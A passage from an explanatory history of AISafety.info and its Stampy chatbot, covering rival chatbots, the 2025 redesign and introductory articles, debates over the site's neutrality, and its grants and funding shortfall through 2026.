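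This is useful evidence about bugs and about how casually most people used the chatbot, but weak evidence of its accuracy. The reviewer was helping to fix the program, did not count right and wrong answers, and does not appear to have checked the answers against the sources.

### Competition from other chatbots

A reader of AISafety.info's EA Forum post *AI Safety Chatbot* asked whether other projects and tools had superseded the chatbot. The reader wanted to build something similar for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. The thread has no answer from the Stampy team, only a link to an attempt with NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a chosen set of documents.

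In the bounty thread, one commenter had predicted that GPT-4 would beat any custom system, with no special programming, if it could take in enough text at once. Someone made a version of ChatGPT that drew on AISafety.info's answers, though a commenter on the launch post said the team's own chatbot showed its sources more accurately. As general chatbots began to search the web and cite what they found, Stampy's remaining advantages were its selected sources and human-written answers.

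The developer of another AI safety chatbot made a more specific criticism in a LessWrong discussion, saying that Stampy was good at returning human-written answers but did not perform well on very unusual questions. Stampy's team had built it to answer those questions. The developer attributed the difference to the chatbots' aims, saying that Stampy's team wanted a program that could link to sources, while the other chatbot was meant to persuade people. A defender of Stampy replied that it had improved a lot on unusual questions, especially in a beta version, but admitted that its answers were too dense for the average person. Neither side gave test results, and the critic had a competing product, so the exchange does not show which chatbot was better.

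The dataset may outlast the chatbot. In the discussion of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, someone who wanted to collect forum posts systematically planned to use the volunteers' code, but noted that it "needs work".

### The latest documented version

At the soft launch in October 2023, the team promised to feature the chatbot more prominently on the site. Later, in Stampys AI Safety Info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, the team promised donors an improved version that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk.

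By October 2025 the dataset's documentation listed Voyage AI as the supplier of the embeddings. The last language model that the project's public documents clearly connect with Stampy is Claude, in the summer of 2024. The team does not seem to have published a list of the models the chatbot could use.

Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* preserves the text of the site's front page from 20 March 2026. The page opened with the argument that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction, followed by links to more arguments and to ways of helping. The chatbot came next, with three suggested questions, starting with "Are AIs conscious?" The team put a warning beside the questions that Stampy can be inaccurate and that visitors should always verify its sources.

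## Redesign, new projects and a shortage of money, 2024 to 2026

The front page of March 2026, with the chatbot near its centre, came out of a long redesign. In October 2023 visitors still arrived at a short list of questions that grew with every click, which readers had found confusing. The team wrote in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* that its volunteer developers hoped to have a working prototype of a new design. The project's donation page also mentioned plans for A/B testing, which means showing visitors different versions of a page and comparing how they behave. The team does not seem to have published any results.

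A prototype of the redesign existed by the summer of 2024. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* eventually identifies some sessions as developers' tests because they came from a separate web address for the redesign. The new front page also needed new text, which came in the spring of 2025.

### A case in four steps

In Longterm Wiki's copy of the page, two links follow the opening warning about extinction, "Wait, AI will do what?" and "I need more arguments". The page then links to the claims that AI is progressing quickly, that it may come to have goals, that it could defeat people in a conflict, and that experts are very worried. Advanced sections below the chatbot cover ideas beyond the basics, predictions about future AI, alignment research, and AI governance (the institutions and policies for managing AI).

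The front page probably took its present form between April 2025 and 20 March 2026, the date of the copy of the whole page. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials* lists two articles linked from the page, *AI is advancing fast* under 16 April 2025 and *AI may pursue goals* under 28 May. A preview of the site from 3 April still had an older introduction, and the new short one was online by 19 April.

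The old design worked best for people who arrived with a question. A list of questions is not much help to someone who has only heard that AI might be dangerous and may not have a question yet. The new page gives that person a claim to accept or doubt, and a link to follow in either case. It also partly addresses a complaint from the soft launch that the section for newcomers reached the topic of extinction too quickly.

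Even so, the four claims leave out a step in the argument. An AI that pursues goals and could win a conflict is dangerous only if its goals set it against people, and none of the headings mentions that possibility. The team covers it in a separate article, *AI's goals may not match ours*, but a visitor who reads only the front page will miss the part of the argument that alignment researchers spend most of their time on. The fourth heading, about worried experts, is a reason to take the other three seriously, not a further step.

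### Less neutral, and more open about it

AISafety.info's older introduction, *Intro to AI safety*, mostly reported what other people thought. It said that many AI researchers regard the alignment problem as unsolved and difficult, and that many top researchers were warning about the dangers of artificial general intelligence. Its replacement, a series of articles with the same title, opens by promising to "explain and build a case for" existential risk from AI. The shorter version, *A case for AI safety*, says that the prospect of superintelligent AI "isn't distant speculation."

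This fits awkwardly with how the site describes itself. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* says the aim is to inform people about the risk of extinction rather than to advocate any particular policy, and that the content should reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general. Where researchers disagree substantially, which the team says is often, the team tries to represent all the major positions.

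On a narrow reading there is no contradiction, because a writer can argue that a danger is real without recommending a law. But people who think the danger is small rarely become AI safety researchers, so a fair summary of the field's opinions can still leave out a view that is common elsewhere. The team does have an article of counterarguments, *What are some arguments why AI safety might be less important?*, and mentions it in AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?*, but the front page doesn't link to it.

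The wording also varies between pages. In its summary of the short introduction, the team wrote that experts disagree about whether people will lose control of AI. On the front page this became "Experts are highly concerned", which is true of many experts but leaves out the disagreement.

Still, the site lost less neutrality than the change of tone suggests, because its answers had always mostly presented views common among people who work on AI safety. Readers can now see more easily that the writers hold those views. But a teacher or journalist looking for a reference work, or a relative who already suspects alarmism, has more reason to look elsewhere.

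### The introductions of 2025

In its *Community Feedback Request*, probably posted between mid-April and late May 2025, the AISafety.info team said it wanted introductions that people would be eager to share with friends, family and colleagues. It described them as concise, non-combative and a "frank presentation of our beliefs."

The short version takes about 16 minutes to read and is for people who will read only one article on the subject. It tells a story in which companies race to create machines smarter than people, but "grow" them rather than build them, so nobody knows how they work. The long version has 14 articles that take three to five minutes each, or about an hour in all, and leads into the rest of the site. It starts with the pace of progress, moves on to the possibility that AI systems will oppose people and then to the consequences, and ends with the lack of a real plan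 and what the reader could do. The part on consequences also covers the great benefits of AI if people develop it safely, which the headings on the front page leave out.

The team asked for any criticism, even if it was only ten words long or explained why the project wasn't worth doing. One commenter had no time to read the articles but recommended collapsible sections, which open when the reader clicks on a title. The commenter argued that people have many different objections to the idea of AI risk. An article answering all of them would be too long to finish, but a reader whose favourite objection was missing wouldn't be persuaded. Collapsible sections, they said, would at least let readers see that an answer exists.

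This was close to the reasoning behind the original Stampy site, whose expanding questions had turned into clutter. The team asked whether links to other pages would do the same job, and the commenter thought they interrupted the reading more. When someone else offered an example with extreme amounts of folding, the reply was that some readers would love it but it was too much for a general audience. Five years after the first bot, the volunteers still faced the difficulty that had led them to build an interactive FAQ, and nobody in the thread had a test for how much folding is too much.

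The articles attracted little discussion on the forums. Six appear in LessWrong's list, with 10 to 23 points each and three comments in total. *AI is advancing fast*, which Vishakha Agrawal posted on the EA Forum on 23 April, is listed under the forum's *AI safety resources and materials* with 2 points and two comments. The articles therefore seem to have had much less public checking by experts than the team had hoped for. The numbers are poor evidence of quality, because forum regulars already know the material and the team wanted feedback mainly on the request itself.

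Agrawal's post was one of several from the site on the EA Forum. Others were part of a series of "featured articles", which the team used to invite feedback on existing pages. In one, the team counted more than 300 other articles on the site, up from 280 live answers at the soft launch. That is slow growth for a project whose original problem was thin content. The writers may have spent their time on rewriting, as the fellows often had, and on the new introductions. They also gave Miles some help with his scripts.

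### The video and the full launch

The introductions were meant to reach a much larger audience than the forums. Miles was making an accompanying video with links to the articles, and the team expected "a big influx of viewers" who would share what they found useful. This appears to be the full launch on Miles's channel that the team had promised in October 2023.

It is not clear that this launch took place. There is no good evidence of when the video came out, if it did, or of any later rise in traffic. The team does not seem to have published a visitor count since the soft launch.

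The team forecast a fairly modest audience for the new introductions, between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views. The lower end is less than the site already received in a month in 2023. Even a successful video would not have changed much unless it brought in people who stayed for the hour-long version or shared the short one.

### Ashgro and the neighbouring projects

AISafety.info is not itself a charity, so its money goes through a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, an American public charity incorporated in Delaware. Ashgro receives grants and donations on behalf of AISafety.info and many other AI safety groups, including Apart Research, which helped to run the first write-a-thon. Each project has its own budget, so a grant to one does not fund another.

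The front page lists two partner projects, AISafety.com and Alignment Ecosystem Development. AISafety.info explains why AI might be dangerous, while the similarly named AISafety.com is a directory for people who want to do something about it. According to *New homepage for AI safety resources*, AISafety.com lists self-study courses, funders and communities. It went through a similar redesign because the old version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user", and its team was considering a chatbot of its own.

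Søren Elverlin, who bought the AISafety.com domain in 2017, leads that project, and Bryce Robertson manages it full time. An unfinished draft of its *About us* page names plex as founder and advisor. The draft lists 1.25 salaried employees, more than 30 volunteers and about $100,000 a year in funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to projects concerned with humanity's long-term survival.

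Some grant managers had feared that the nonprofit Alignment Ecosystem Development was spreading itself too thin. The grant they approved paid for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time staff for a year, according to Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2023 to March 2024*. AISafety.com's draft has the same staffing, so the nonprofit's money probably pays mainly for AISafety.com. The projects share people, though. The volunteer who reviewed the chatbot recordings asked someone called Bryce, most likely Robertson, for newer ones.

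### Grants in 2024 and 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round in the second half of 2024 brought AISafety.info less than the results suggest at first glance. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists "AI Safety Info" with a recommendation of $47,000 and, in brackets, a Speculation Grant of $60,000. Speculation Grants are advances that the fund pays before its evaluators finish comparing applications.

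The $60,000 advance counted towards the $47,000 recommendation, so the project received $60,000 in total, not $107,000. The fund reports that advances exceeded recommendations by $0.85 million across the round. Seven organisations in its table had an advance larger than their recommendation, and the differences add up to about $847,000 only if AISafety.info's is $13,000. The evaluators had recommended less than the project had already been paid, so the project received no new money at the end of the round.

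Nearly half of the $47,000 came from a simulated evaluator that the fund created by averaging the judgments of the twelve real ones. The six evaluators in the main track accounted for another $20,000, the three in a track on freedom for $4,000, and the three in a track on fairness for nothing. The project usually spent about $12,000 a month, so $60,000 would last five months.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, again through Ashgro, but does not list AISafety.info. This does not show that the fund rejected AISafety.info, since the team may not have applied and the fund states that its table contains most, but not all, of its recommendations.

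### "Keep Stampy Alive"

Stampys AI Safety Info wrote in an online appeal for donations that "Stampy is about to die." The team had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was working with what it called a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, which it said would last three to four months. At the reduced rate the money would have lasted more than six months, so the team evidently meant to bring people back and return to its old rate of spending.

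The appeal has no date, but 2025 is more likely than 2024. In it, the team promised to finish a video with Miles, and he was working on one for the site in the spring of 2025. A commenter on *Focus*, an assessment of Miles's YouTube videos for donors, wrote in late November 2025 that AISafety.info had recently had a "funding crunch" and that several staff members had to come off the payroll. The commenter also described Miles as the project's owner, mostly in an advisory role, and his videos as a largely separate project with no urgent need of money. Neither clue is conclusive, since the video could have taken more than a year and the project could have run short of money more than once.

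The team committed to finishing the video and an improved chatbot whatever happened. With more money, it would turn the chatbot into an "epistemic rationality assistant", presumably a tool to help people reason about what to believe. It would also make more videos for Miles and short videos of its own, translate the best AI safety articles, run outreach summits and write more articles. These were ambitious plans for a few months' funding, and the team described the new formats as experiments. The project had earlier promised on its donation page something closer to a reference site, with more fellowships, a search function that other websites could embed and, given enough money, hired developers and a chief executive.

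By February 2026 five supporters had given $375 through the appeal, and by May the total was $395. This is about 1 percent of the goal, or two days' spending at the reduced rate. The project may also have received larger donations by other routes. One supporter on the charity's page, Richard Schwall, is probably the Rick Schwall whose organisation paid for the first fellowship. He called Miles's videos important and added that Stampy "looks promising, also."

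### The site in 2026

The project continued after its appeal for money. Alignment Research Feed, a service that collects new writing on AI safety, lists an article from the site dated 26 February 2026, *What is a representation theorem?* It concerns the conditions under which a person's choices between uncertain outcomes fit the pattern of someone maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability. The site was thus still adding specialist material, alongside the introductions the team had written for friends and relatives.

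In March the front page had a banner for a three-minute survey to help the team decide its strategy and priorities. The page also had links for donating, writing or working on the code, and an invitation to join the team on Discord, where the project had started. The team does not seem to have published recent figures for how many members are active on the server or how many paid staff remain.
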